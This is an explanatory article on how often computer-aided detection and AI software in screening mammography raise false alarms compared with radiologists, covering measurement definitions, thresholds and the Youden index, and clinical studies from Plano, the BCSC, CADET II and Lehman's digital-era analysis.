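# Computer-aided detection in screening mammography: how its false-positive rate compares with that of human readers, and why

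## How mammograms are screened and what counts as a false positive

Computer-aided detection software analyses mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, and marks areas that may be cancer. Clinics have used it since the late 1990s in screening, the routine examination of women without symptoms. Very few of these women have cancer, so most alarms, whether from the software or a human reader, are false positives, meaning alarms about women who do not have cancer.

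Many computer-aided detection systems, when working alone, raise more false alarms than radiologists, the doctors who read the images. Some do as well as radiologists or better, and the difference often disappears once a radiologist makes the final decision. The size of the difference also depends on what counts as a false alarm and on the software's threshold (the score above which it raises an alarm). For example, software can wrongly mark the images of most healthy women without any extra women being called back to the clinic, if radiologists dismiss those marks.

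### The examination and the reading

A screening examination normally produces four images. A technologist compresses each breast between two plates and X-rays it once from above and once at an angle from the side. Two views are needed because an X-ray image is flat, so overlapping layers of normal tissue can look like a lump. Tomosynthesis, often called 3D mammography, reduces this problem by reconstructing thin slices of the breast.

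The reader checks for four main kinds of finding. American radiologists describe them in the vocabulary of BI-RADS, a reporting system whose terms the American College of Radiology's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) summarizes. A mass takes up space, bulges outward and is usually denser in the middle than at the edge. Calcifications are specks of calcium. The form lists eight typically benign kinds, including the parallel tracks of a calcified artery, and four suspicious ones, such as fine branching lines. In architectural distortion, the tissue looks pulled out of shape but no definite mass is visible. An asymmetry is a patch of glandular-looking tissue in one breast that does not qualify as a mass. If it shows in only one view, it is often overlapping normal tissue. If it shows in both, the reader compares it with the same place in the other breast, and treats it with suspicion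 if it is new or more conspicuous than on a prior mammogram, an earlier one of the same woman.

Readers also grade breast density, the share of the breast that consists of glandular and fibrous tissue. Fat looks dark on a mammogram, while glandular tissue and tumours both look white. Category A breasts are almost entirely fatty, B breasts have scattered dense areas, C breasts are dense enough in places to hide small masses, and D breasts are extremely dense, so mammography misses more cancers in them. Radiologists disagree most about cases between B and C, as DenseBreast-info's *Mammography AI Screening Tools, Comparative Tables* notes, and this border separates "not dense" from "dense" breasts. The latest BI-RADS manual, which the American College of Radiology (2025) released on 1 December 2025, keeps the four categories but puts more weight on the densest region of the breast, according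 to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Studies that split their results by density therefore depend on radiologists' judgement, and the criteria for that judgement have recently changed slightly.

Finally, the reader either returns the woman to routine screening or recalls her for further tests. In Britain, the National Health Service (NHS) sets out those tests in its *Clinical guidance for breast cancer screening assessment*: more imaging, usually mammography and ultrasound, then a clinical examination, and a needle biopsy if the findings warrant one.

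In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each examination. European programmes mostly use double reading, in which two readers judge each examination. If they disagree, a third reader can decide or the two can discuss the case. The European Commission's breast cancer initiative (ECIBC) considered both options in its guideline work, and both count as arbitration in the broad sense. Some British services convene a small panel instead, and under the NHS's *Arbitration guidance* a service may also arbitrate cases that both readers flagged.

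Arbitration can overrule a single reader's false alarm, so a screening programme's recalls do not show how many alarms its readers raised. Comparing software's raw alarms with recalls after arbitration therefore means comparing a single reader with a group of readers.

### How the software finds things

The first commercial system was the ImageChecker M1000, made by the Californian company R2 Technology. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it on 26 June 1998, according to the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record. It was meant to help radiologists notice cancers they would otherwise overlook. The FDA (1998) estimated that for every 80 cancers found by routine screening, another 20 went undetected until later, and that in about half of those 20 the radiologist had overlooked visible signs. The radiologist was to read the films as usual, then turn on the system's marks and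 look again at the marked spots. The makers had a reason to have the system mark freely, because a missing mark could leave a cancer undetected, while an unnecessary one took only a glance to check.

*Computer-aided diagnosis becomes a reality in mammography* (Hardin, 1999) described how the machine worked. A technician fed the film into a laser scanner, which converted it to a digital image of roughly 6,000 by 6,000 pixels. One half of the program then picked out points brighter than a set level, some only 40 micrometres across. Three or more of them within an area about 2.5 millimetres wide made a candidate cluster of calcifications. (Under today's BI-RADS lexicon, radiologists generally need at least five within a centimetre to call them grouped, so the program accepted fewer specks but required them to be closer together.) The other half traced the outlines of larger bright patches from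 changes in brightness, and looked for spicules, the bright spokes that radiate from many cancers. The program weighted the features by their shape and grouping. If the weight passed a fixed threshold, a monitor above the film showed a triangle for calcifications or an asterisk for a mass. Processing four images took about four minutes.

Later first-generation software, called "classic CAD" from here on, followed much the same plan. The 2020 review *Methods Used in Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Breast Cancer Detection Using Mammograms* divides it into image enhancement, feature extraction, feature selection and classification. The program sharpens the image and measures each candidate's size, shape, margin, texture and contrast with the surroundings. Its designers keep the measurements that best separate cancer from normal tissue, and a statistical classifier combines those into a score. According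 to the same review, radiologists find masses harder to detect than calcifications because masses resemble the normal tissue around them. This resemblance also makes masses harder to distinguish by measuring brightness and outline.

The newer deep-learning software, called an "AI system" from here on, doesn't use hand-designed measurements. Developers train a large neural network on many mammograms with known outcomes, adjusting its internal weights until its output matches those outcomes. They don't define features such as spicules for the network, which learns its features from the images during training. ImageChecker also had a neural network, which R2 had trained on hundreds of mammograms, but people designed the features it used.

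Classic CAD only marks suspicious sites, while an AI system also gives a suspicion score to each site and to the whole examination. A clinic can use the examination score to rank examinations or choose its own threshold, so the system's false-positive rate depends on the threshold chosen.

ImageChecker entered the market as a Class III device, the FDA's strictest category. In early 2020 the FDA moved this kind of software to Class II, where a manufacturer can get clearance by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

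### Prompting, second reading, triage and reading alone

The meaning of a false-positive rate depends on how the software was used. In the oldest use, prompting, the software marks possible abnormalities and the radiologist makes the decision. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance for manufacturers, distinguishes two versions of prompting. In the first, used with ImageChecker, the radiologist completes a reading before the marks appear. In the second, called concurrent reading, the marks are available from the start.

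The FDA calls the first version "second reader" use, but in Europe the phrase suggests a different arrangement, in which the software can replace one of the two human readers and independently classify an examination as suspicious or not. Open Access Government's *Artificial intelligence AI in mammographic screening in Norway* (2024) lists this as one of three possible uses in the Norwegian programme, along with decision support and triage. A radiologist can immediately dismiss a false prompt, whereas a false alarm from an independent second reader counts as one of the two readings and usually leads to arbitration. From here on, "second reader" means the European arrangement.

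In triage, the software sorts examinations into groups before anyone reads them, for example so that those with low scores get one human reader instead of two. The FDA treats triage software as a separate class of device. If a programme lets the software clear the low-scoring group with no human reader, that group falls under the last possibility, software reading alone, which is still unusual in practice. According to RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to US radiology regulation, most computer-aided devices with FDA authorization are meant to support a decision, not make the primary diagnosis. False-positive rates for software alone therefore usually come from tests on stored images.

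### Marks, examinations and recalls

Engineers tend to count false-positive marks, which are marks where there is no cancer. *Automated Feature Set Selection and Its Application to MCC Identification* (2013) reports a typical result, 92% sensitivity with 0.65 false positives per image, for a research program that detects clusters of calcifications. At that rate, a four-image examination would have 2.6 false-positive marks. Some papers count per image and others per set of images, so anyone who overlooks the unit can be wrong by a factor of four. The count also depends on the rule for what counts as a hit. The rule might require a mark to overlap the tumour's outline, or the mark's centre to fall inside it, and the FDA asks manufacturers to set the rule before they begin testing. Women with cancer can also have false-positive marks if the software marks healthy tissue elsewhere in the breast.

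Clinical researchers more often count examinations. Here each woman's images get one verdict, suspicious or normal, and a false-positive examination is a suspicious verdict on a woman without cancer. The standard measures all come from this count:

- Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whose examination is classed as suspicious.
- Specificity is the share of women without cancer whose examination is classed as normal.
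- The false-positive rate is one minus specificity, or FP / (FP + TN), where FP is the number of false-positive examinations and TN the number of healthy women with a normal verdict.
- Positive predictive value is the share of suspicious results that prove to be cancer.

An AI system's examination score converts directly into a verdict of suspicious or not suspicious. Classic CAD gives no examination score, so a researcher has to create a rule for reaching a verdict from its marks. The obvious rule, which treats any examination with a mark as suspicious, penalizes software that places many marks.

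Screening programmes count recalls. *Flemish breast cancer screening programme*, a review of that programme's results from 2002 to 2016, defines a false-positive recall as any recall that does not lead to a screen-detected cancer, and expresses the rate per 1,000 women screened. The overall recall rate differs slightly because it also includes the women who turn out to have cancer.

Suppose the software places three marks on the four images of a healthy woman's examination. Two are triangles on the same calcified artery in her left breast, one in each view. The third is an asterisk on a patch of overlapping tissue in her right breast. The radiologist recognises the artery, sees that the patch is absent from the other view, and returns her to routine screening. The software has made three false-positive marks, or 0.75 per image, which count as one false-positive examination under the any-mark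 rule. There is no false-positive recall. For a hundred women like her, the software's specificity would be zero, while the radiologist, who recalled none of them, would have a specificity of 100%. An AI system could make the same three marks without producing a false-positive examination if her overall score stayed below the threshold.

The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium (BCSC) is a research network that pools US mammography records. Its *BCSC Standard Definitions, Version 4* (2025) counts an initial reading as positive if the radiologist asks for more imaging or assigns "probably benign" or any more suspicious category. Before 2014, the network counted a "probably benign" reading as positive only if the radiologist wanted more imaging immediately, so older American figures are not exactly comparable with newer ones. False positives can also be counted after the further imaging, as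 biopsy recommendations for women without cancer. These are much less common than false-positive recalls, but both can be reported as "false positives".

### How long a woman must stay free of cancer

No test establishes on the day of screening that a woman has no cancer, so researchers count her as cancer-free if she is not diagnosed within a fixed period. The American consortium generally uses one year. The Flemish programme counts cancers diagnosed in the 24 months after a negative screen, which it calls interval cancers.

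A radiologist might recall a woman whose further tests find nothing but who is diagnosed with cancer ten months after the screen. Under the American rule, her screening result was a true positive because the cancer was diagnosed within a year. Under the Flemish rule, a cancer counts as screen-detected only if it is diagnosed within three months of the first follow-up assessment. Hers was diagnosed later, so her recall counts as a false positive and her cancer as an interval cancer.

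The length of follow-up can matter even more for software. Suppose an AI system flags an examination that the radiologist passed as normal, and cancer appears 18 months later. The flag counts as a false positive with one year of follow-up but as a true positive with two, provided the software marked the right place. Short follow-up therefore tends to make software look worse than it is when it marks early signs of undiagnosed cancer.

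Even under a shared one-year rule, the same reading can be classified differently. In the consortium's example, a negative screen on 1 January 2000 is followed by a positive screen and a cancer diagnosis on 1 November. The American College of Radiology uses a strict 365 days, so it counts the January reading as a false negative. The consortium ends the follow-up at the November screen, so it counts the January reading as a true negative, which raises the measured sensitivity.

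The definition of cancer also varies. Both the consortium and the American College of Radiology include ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts. The consortium excludes lobular carcinoma in situ, a growth in the milk-producing lobules, but the college's *ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Manual* (2025) now includes two forms of it, pleomorphic and florid. A recall that leads to either diagnosis is a false positive in the consortium's statistics but a true positive in an audit that follows the new manual.

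## Why a rare disease and a low threshold produce many false alarms

About 6 in every 1,000 women who attend screening have breast cancer. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) reports 130 cancers in 22,673 examinations in a Swiss programme. Any alarm raised for the other 994 women in each 1,000 is false, so even an accurate test raises more false alarms than true ones.

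The positive predictive value (PPV) depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, which is the share of the women screened who have cancer:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

In a group of 1,000 women, 6 of whom have cancer, a test with 90% sensitivity finds 5.4 cancers on average. If its specificity is 95%, it also flags 5% of the 994 women without cancer, which makes about 50 false alarms and a positive predictive value (PPV) of 10%. If its specificity is 90%, there are about 99 false alarms and the PPV is 5%. Finding all 6 cancers at 95% specificity would raise the PPV only from 10% to 11%. For half of its alarms to be correct, the original test would need a specificity of about 99.5%.

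Prevalence changes the predictive value of a test without changing its sensitivity or specificity, as *From blue November to broader diagnosis* shows with simulated test results. This matters because developers often test software on image sets with a far higher proportion of cancers than a clinic would see. In the main study of AccuDetect, a classic CAD product, 120 of the 240 examinations showed cancer, according to the FDA summary reproduced in Innolitics' *PARASCRIPT ACCUDETECT 6.1.0*. At that prevalence, a test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would have a positive predictive value of 95%.

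### The same calculation for marks

The imbalance is greater for marks, because each woman has four images and each image can have several marks. At 0.5 false marks per image, screening 1,000 women produces 2,000 false marks, compared with at most 6 cancers.

Several products had higher rates than that. The table draws on two published tests and on FDA summaries for AccuDetect and for MammoReader, an earlier product whose record appears in Innolitics' *SECOND LOOK*. Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, tested a system made by CADx on films from Florence, including 31 that radiologists had passed as normal before a cancer appeared. Mayo, Kent and colleagues (2019), in *Reduction of False-Positive Markings on Mammograms*, compared ImageChecker with a prototype AI system, cmAssist, on mammograms taken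 in early 2013.

| Software | Year reported | False marks per image | Cancers marked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MammoReader | 2002 | 0.83 | 89% | Innolitics |
| CADx system | 2003 | 1.06 (includes correct marks) | 16 of 31 | Ciatto and colleagues |
| AccuDetect 6.1.0 | 2013 | 0.43 | 87% | Innolitics |
| ImageChecker 10.0 | 2019 | 0.92 | 3 of 3 | Mayo and colleagues |
| cmAssist prototype | 2019 | 0.29 | 3 of 3 | Mayo and colleagues |

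The rows come from different sets of images, so they can't be used to rank the products, except for the two that Mayo and colleagues ran on the same examinations. Newer software doesn't always make fewer false marks. *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for Detection of Invasive Lobular Carcinoma* (2023) reports 3.9 false marks per mammogram for cmAssist, whose prototype made about 1.2 per four-image examination.

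The share of MammoReader's marks that are correct depends heavily on prevalence. On examinations with cancer, it made an average of 1.53 correct marks and 2.32 false ones, so 40% of those marks were correct. On examinations without cancer, it made an average of 3.32 marks, all false. If 1,000 women were screened and 6 had cancer, those rates would give about 9 correct marks and 3,300 false ones, or roughly one correct mark in 360.

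### Threshold and discrimination

Examinations with cancer tend to get higher suspicion scores than those without, but the scores overlap. Lowering the threshold therefore catches more cancers but also flags more women without cancer.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis for every possible threshold. At the bottom left, the threshold is so high that the software flags nobody, and at the top right it is so low that the software flags everybody. Random scores would give a straight diagonal between these corners. A useful test gives a curve above the diagonal, usually steep at first and then flatter, because a high threshold catches conspicuous cancers with few false alarms, but catching the faint ones requires a lower threshold that produces many more. The area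 under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen examination with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen one without. It measures discrimination, the ability to tell the two groups apart, whatever the threshold. Engineers draw a similar curve for the marks the software places on images, with false marks per image on the horizontal axis.

Suppose reader A finds 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 5% of healthy women, while reader B finds 90% and wrongly flags 11%. In 1,000 women, A raises about 50 false alarms and B about 109. B may be worse at telling cancer from normal tissue, or may only have a lower threshold. To find out, we could have A lower its threshold until it also finds 90% of cancers. If A's false-positive rate then rises to 11%, the two readers discriminate equally well at that detection rate and differed only in threshold. If it rises to 7%, B is worse. If it rises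 to 15%, B is better, even though B raised about twice as many false alarms at the original thresholds.

Radiologists can't easily adjust their own thresholds, but researchers can move an AI system's threshold until its sensitivity matches theirs, and then compare specificities. They need enough cancers to establish that the sensitivities match. Mayo and colleagues found 69% fewer false marks per image with the AI prototype than with ImageChecker and no loss of sensitivity, but their 245 examinations included only three cancers. A system that marks half of all cancers would mark all three one time in eight. The prototype may well have discriminated better, but a higher threshold could also have produced much of the reduction in false marks.

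Two systems can be compared without matching if one makes fewer false marks and also finds more cancers. The FDA approved new versions of the ImageChecker software in January 1999 and April 2000. Both versions made fewer unnecessary marks and found more masses, according to beudamed's *P970058 S002* and *P970058 S006*. Raising the threshold alone would have removed marks but also lost cancers, so R2 must have improved the program's discrimination.

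### Why the makers of classic CAD accepted so many marks

The 2008 experiment *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* set the thresholds of a classic CAD system to detect about 85% of masses and 98% of calcifications. At those thresholds, the system made 2.5 false marks per four-film examination, 1.5 of them for masses.

Designers aim so high because the software helps only when it marks cancers that radiologists miss, and many of those are faint. MammoReader's makers tested it on earlier mammograms, all read as normal at the time, from 327 women who were later diagnosed with cancer. Three radiologists reviewed each mammogram and judged whether the future cancer had been suspicious enough for a recall. The software had marked 39 of the 53 cancers that all three considered suspicious enough, but only 26 of the 56 that just one did. Marking more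 of the second group would have required a lower threshold or a better program.

The potential gain from classic CAD looked large. Ulissey's *Computer-aided detection in mammography* (2006) describes an influential study in which a panel judged that 27% of cancers had been visible, and worth acting on, in mammograms that radiologists had passed as normal one or two years earlier. Classic CAD marked 77% of those cancers, which suggested that it could lead to earlier diagnosis of about 21% of all cancers. CancerNetwork's *FDA approves ImageChecker computer system* reported a smaller gain when the FDA approved the product, from about 80 to almost 88 of every 100 cancers detected.

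By comparison, a false mark seemed to take only a few seconds of the reader's time. Ciatto and colleagues made this argument explicitly for the CADx system, which had marked 82% of the cancer-free examinations in their test. They wrote that the system was meant to alert the reader to areas that deserved a second look, not to make a diagnosis.

On reading time alone, the case for the software is fairly good if the promised benefit is real. Mayo and colleagues used earlier research showing that a radiologist needs about 7 seconds to check a mass mark and 3 seconds to check a calcification mark. They estimated that checking ImageChecker's false marks would take 589 hours per 100,000 examinations. About 600 of those women would have cancer. If the software raised detection from 80% to 88%, it would find 48 more cancers and require about 12 hours of a radiologist's time for each, which many clinics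 would accept.

But the extra reading time per additional cancer depends heavily on how many additional cancers the software helps find. In the clinic where Ulissey worked, reading 60 examinations took about 75 minutes with the software instead of an hour. In the first year, the software helped find 8 additional cancers in nearly 13,000 examinations, or one for every 7 hours of extra reading. In later years it helped find perhaps one or two a year, although the clinic was reading two to three times as many mammograms. If the extra time per examination stayed the same, each additional cancer then took roughly 50 to 160 hours. Ulissey suggests that the radiologists may have learned from the software's marks, or that the first year had cleared a backlog of overlooked cancers. Either would mean that the software had done some good, but that its benefit shrank while radiologists still had to review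 its marks.

The larger problem is that the argument assumes radiologists will dismiss practically every false mark. With 2,000 false marks per 1,000 women, a radiologist who wrongly accepts one in a hundred could recall up to 20 more healthy women, raising the recall rate by two percentage points. In the first year at Ulissey's clinic, radiologists rejected 97.4% of all marks, according to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, yet the recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. About 150 more women were recalled for the 8 extra cancers. In a test by MammoReader's makers before approval, radiologists similarly recalled 15.1% of women without the software and 18.1% with it. At 3.3 marks per examination, one extra recall for about every 110 marks would account for the whole increase. A single false mark is therefore nearly harmless, as the makers supposed, but the software produced thousands of them for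 every few cancers.

### The Youden index

Many researchers choose an AI system's threshold with the Youden index:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J is the height of the ROC curve above the diagonal, and the "optimal" threshold is the one that maximizes J. The index gives equal weight to a percentage point of sensitivity and a percentage point of specificity. In 1,000 screened women, however, a point of sensitivity corresponds to 0.06 of a cancer and a point of specificity to about 10 false alarms. Maximizing J therefore allows up to 166 false alarms to avoid one missed cancer.

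Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, derives this in general. Let P be the prevalence, and let r be the weight given to classifying women with cancer correctly, leaving 1 − r for healthy women. The value of a threshold is then

P × sensitivity × r + (1 − P) × specificity × (1 − r)

If r equals 1 − P, sensitivity and specificity are both multiplied by P(1 − P), so the best threshold is the one with the highest J. Anyone who uses the index to choose a threshold therefore implicitly sets r to 1 − P. The two errors then count equally only at a prevalence of 50%. A missed case counts as much as 3 false alarms at a prevalence of 25%, and as much as 166 at 0.6%.

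Reader B, for example, scores better than reader A on the index, with a J of 0.79 against 0.75. But in 1,000 women, B finds only 0.6 more cancers than A and raises 60 more false alarms, or about 100 for each additional cancer.

Real systems show the same pattern. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (2026) applied the Youden index to scores from Mirai, a deep-learning model, for 114,229 examinations. The resulting threshold classed 29,009 as suspicious. Only 641 of these involved cancer, so 97.8% of the alarms were false. In the Swiss programme, a Youden threshold flagged 18.6% of examinations, while the radiologists had recalled 3.1% of the women. The index doesn't always give such a low threshold, because the result also depends on the shape of the ROC curve. In *Diagnostic capabilities of artificial intelligence as an additional reader* (2024),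 it gave a specificity of 93% and a sensitivity of only 72%.

Whether 166 false alarms per missed cancer is too many depends on what follows an alarm. Smits accepts that the Youden index can make sense for screening if a positive result only sends someone to a doctor. If an alarm means one more look by a radiologist, a programme might tolerate many. Pamova, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds*, reject the index for the opposite reason, that it misses too much disease. They want AI to read first and radiologists to follow. Their alternative threshold raised the highest sensitivity among their three systems from 72% to 99%, but the lowest specificity fell from 75% to 48%. Their abstract also reports a threefold reduction in false-positive rates, which is hard to reconcile with that fall. If every alarm meant a recall,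 a specificity of 48% would bring back more than half of healthy women.

A programme can avoid the hidden ratio by stating its own. If it will accept 20 false alarms for each additional cancer detected, then by Smits's formula it should stop lowering the threshold once another percentage point of false positives adds less than about 8 points of sensitivity. Under the Youden index, it would keep lowering the threshold until the gain fell below one point.

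## Classic CAD in clinics: before-and-after studies, registries and a trial

Classic CAD got its reputation for false positives from studies in clinics, where radiologists saw its marks and decided which to act on. These studies measured the radiologists' decisions, not the software's own error rate, so a published false-positive rate "with CAD" is what remains after radiologists have dismissed most of the false marks.

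### One clinic in Texas

Freer and Ulissey published the first large clinical study in 2001, covering 12,860 women at Ulissey's clinic in Plano, Texas. The radiologists recorded their decisions both before and after seeing ImageChecker's marks, so differences between patients or readers could not distort the result.

The recall rate rose by 1.2 percentage points, while the number of cancers found rose from 41 to 49 and the share at an early stage from 73% to 78%. Of the women sent for biopsy, 38% had cancer, with or without the software. If every cancer diagnosis followed a biopsy, there were about 21 more biopsies with the software, 13 of them in women without cancer.

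*Microcalcifications can't escape CAD-enhanced mammography* reports that Freer, presenting the results at a radiology conference, denied that CAD had unduly raised recall rates. The figures partly support him. The false-positive rate rose from about 6.2% to 7.3%, but about one in 19 of the additional recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about one in 20 of the recalls the radiologists made before seeing the CAD marks.

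Those results came from one clinic in its first year with the software. But a larger 2004 study by David Gur and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh found no significant change in recalls or cancer detection, as Yee notes in *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study*. It compared 59,139 examinations that 24 radiologists had read with classic CAD and 56,432 read without it.

### Fenton's three studies

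Classic CAD spread quickly. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began paying for it in the early 2000s, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*. The statistician Donald Berry attributed its popularity partly to that payment, which was $16.50 per examination in 2008. Yee (2011), in *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*, also quotes his view that CAD's marks reassured radiologists and might help them defend a malpractice suit.

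Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and his colleagues asked what the software did in ordinary practice. Their first study, in 2007, used records from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium on 429,345 mammograms, taken at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven facilities had adopted ImageChecker. After they did so:

- recalls rose from 10.1% to 13.2% of examinations;
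- specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%;
- biopsies rose from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 examinations;
- cancers found barely moved, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000.

Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but chance could easily explain the increase because the examinations read with CAD included only 156 cancers. Fenton's team estimated that the software led to 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer found. The corresponding number of recalls in Plano was 19.

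The study provoked an outcry. As Yee recounts, critics pointed out that radiologists had used CAD for only 7% of the mammograms, and that different radiologists had read with and without it. The second criticism has less force against the before-and-after comparison, because the seven facilities' patients and radiologists changed little over the period. These facilities started with unusually low recall rates, which might have drifted up towards the average anyway, but they rose well above the 11.2% average at facilities that never adopted CAD. A study of this kind can't rule out that something else changed at the seven facilities at the same time.

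In the second, much larger study, *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (2011), Fenton's team analysed more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 women, taken between 1998 and 2006. Of 90 facilities in seven states, 25 adopted CAD and used it for an average of 27.5 months. The records cover the years and states of the first study, so this was more an extension of that study than an independent test.

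The harm was smaller this time. At the facilities that adopted CAD, specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4% and recalls rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, according to NEJM Clinician. Yee gives a typical rise in the false-positive rate from 8% to 9%, twice the half-point rise in the raw figures. The difference probably comes from statistical adjustment. After adjusting for women's age, breast density and other factors, the researchers found an odds ratio of 0.87 for specificity, meaning that CAD cut the odds of a correct all-clear by 13%. Applying that ratio to the original specificity of 91.9% gives 90.8%, or a false-positive rate of about 9.2%.

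The researchers again found no gain in cancer detection, according to MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* (2011). The raw detection rate fell from 3.6 to 3.2 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, but after adjustment the odds of detecting a cancer were practically unchanged (odds ratio 1.01).

In the third study, *Short-Term Outcomes of Screening Mammography Using Computer-Aided Detection* (2013), Fenton and colleagues looked at the tests that women on Medicare had after screening. The study covered 163,099 women aged 67 to 89, who had 409,459 mammograms between 2001 and 2006. CAD raised the odds of further mammography by 28%, of ultrasound by 7% and of biopsy by 10%, according to *Breast CAD's effectiveness questioned again in new study*. If 10% of women would have had further mammography without CAD, a 28% increase in the odds would make it about 12.5%.

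This study's results on cancer detection were more favorable to CAD. According to The ASCO Post, CAD helped detect some early invasive cancers but mainly increased detection of ductal carcinoma in situ. The benefit of finding more in situ cancers is hard to judge because they progress slowly or not at all. The 2007 study had found a similar pattern, with 34% more in situ cancers and 12% fewer invasive ones after clinics adopted CAD, though either change could have been due to chance.

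### One reader with software against two readers

*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports the British trial CADET II, in which Fiona Gilbert of the University of Aberdeen and her colleagues tested whether one reader with CAD could replace the two readers already used in British screening. They randomly assigned 31,057 women at three English centres to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both, in a ratio of 1:1:28. Nearly all the films were therefore read both ways, and the main comparison was between the two results for each woman.

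Pairs of readers found 199 of the 227 cancers, and single readers with CAD found 198. But the single readers recalled 3.9% of women, against 3.4% for the pairs, which is roughly 150 more recalls in about 28,000 women. Their specificity was 96.9%, against 97.4% for the pairs. Yee (2008) reports in *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* that the readers were 17 radiologists, two breast clinicians and eight specially trained radiographers, and that they used version 8.1 of ImageChecker's software. Gilbert told Yee that programmes using CAD should add arbitration to keep recalls low.

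An earlier British study of 6,111 examinations found a larger difference, with recall rates of 6.1% for one reader with CAD and 5.0% for two readers. The systematic review *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* found the evidence on such comparisons too conflicting for a firm conclusion.

These results don't show how many false alarms CAD adds to those a single reader would make without it. The extra recalls in CADET II may have occurred partly because there was no second reader to overrule a false alarm, and the trial can't separate that effect from the effect of CAD's marks.

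Whether CAD produces more recalls depends on what it is compared with. Matthew Gromet, a radiologist in Charlotte, North Carolina, reviewed 231,221 screening mammograms. Reading with CAD produced more recalls than one reader alone but fewer than two readers, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Breast screening trial favors computer-aided detection* (2008). In England, CAD had produced more recalls than two readers. The difference may reflect how pairs settle disagreements. A pair will recall more women than either reader alone if one reader's suspicion is enough for a recall, but may recall fewer if the two have to agree or go to arbitration.

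### Digital mammograms and the missing loss of specificity

All of Fenton's consortium data came from the film era or the changeover to digital images. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues repeated the comparison using only digital mammograms, again from the consortium. Between 2003 and 2009, 271 radiologists at 66 facilities had read 495,818 examinations with CAD and 129,807 without it.

Specificity was no lower with CAD (91.6%) than without it (91.4%), and the recall rates were 8.7% and 9.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.94 to 1.11, so the data are hard to reconcile with a loss of specificity of more than about half a percentage point. This range is compatible with the raw change in Fenton's second study but not with the three-point drop in the first.

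Those percentages come from a statistical model. In the raw counts, radiologists recalled 9.9% of women without cancer when they used CAD and 8.6% when they didn't, a gap in the direction Fenton had found. It disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between radiologists, women, registries and years. They needed to adjust because 82 of the radiologists always used CAD and another 82 never did, and radiologists vary widely in how readily they recall women. A raw comparison therefore can't separate the effect of CAD from differences between the radiologists who used it and those who didn't.

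The best evidence comes from the other 107 radiologists, who read some examinations with CAD and some without. Comparing each radiologist's own readings with and without CAD gave an odds ratio for specificity of 1.02 (interval 0.99 to 1.05). The lower end of that interval would mean a loss of about a tenth of a percentage point in specificity. The comparison wasn't randomized, since a radiologist might work with CAD at one site and without it at another, but it removes the most obvious distortion, which is differences between radiologists.

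Specificity appeared worse with CAD in one subgroup, women with no prior mammogram (75.9% with CAD, 81.6% without), but after adjustment the difference could be due to chance. In women with extremely dense breasts, specificity was higher with CAD (91.4% against 89.5%). With this many subgroups, a few differences in either direction are to be expected.

So classic CAD did not always lead radiologists to raise more false alarms, even though it placed many false marks. But in Lehman's study they found no more cancers with it, detecting 4.1 per 1,000 women either way. The 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD had a sensitivity of 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it, although Lehman's team advised caution about that subgroup result. Wendie Berg, a radiologist at the University of Pittsburgh, had already warned in 2011 that readers might be growing complacent about subtle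 masses, which CAD marked less reliably than calcifications.

The table converts the main results to false-positive rates. The Plano figures are calculated from the study's recall rates and cancers found, and Lehman's figures are modelled. The table omits Fenton's Medicare study because it counted follow-up tests.

| Study | Images | CAD compared with | Rate without CAD | Rate with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
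| Freer and Ulissey, 2001 | Film | Same reader before seeing marks | 6.2% | 7.3% |
| Fenton, 2007 | Film | Same facilities before adoption | 9.8% | 12.8% |
| CADET II, 2008 | Film | Two readers | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| Fenton, 2011 | Film | Same facilities before adoption | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Lehman, 2015 | Digital | Readings without CAD | 8.6% | 8.4% |

The British rates are far lower in both columns. A woman's chance of a false alarm evidently depends more on national practice than on whether her radiologist uses CAD.

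### Nishikawa's objection

Robert Nishikawa, a medical physicist then at the University of Chicago, argued at a conference in Berlin in 2011 that most studies of CAD could not have measured its benefit. He was criticizing the before-and-after design, and his argument depends on what happens to cancers that radiologists miss.

Suppose 100 new cancers become detectable each year, and radiologists miss 20 of them but find those 20 at the next year's screening. Each year there are then 120 cancers to find, 100 new and 20 missed the year before, and radiologists find 100. Now suppose CAD halves the number missed. In the first year with CAD, radiologists find 110 of the 120 cancers and miss 10. In the second year there are only 110 to find, and they again miss 10, so they find 100, as they did before CAD. A researcher who compares the years before CAD with the years after its first year will see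 no change in the number of cancers found, even though each year radiologists now find 10 cancers that they would otherwise have found a year later.

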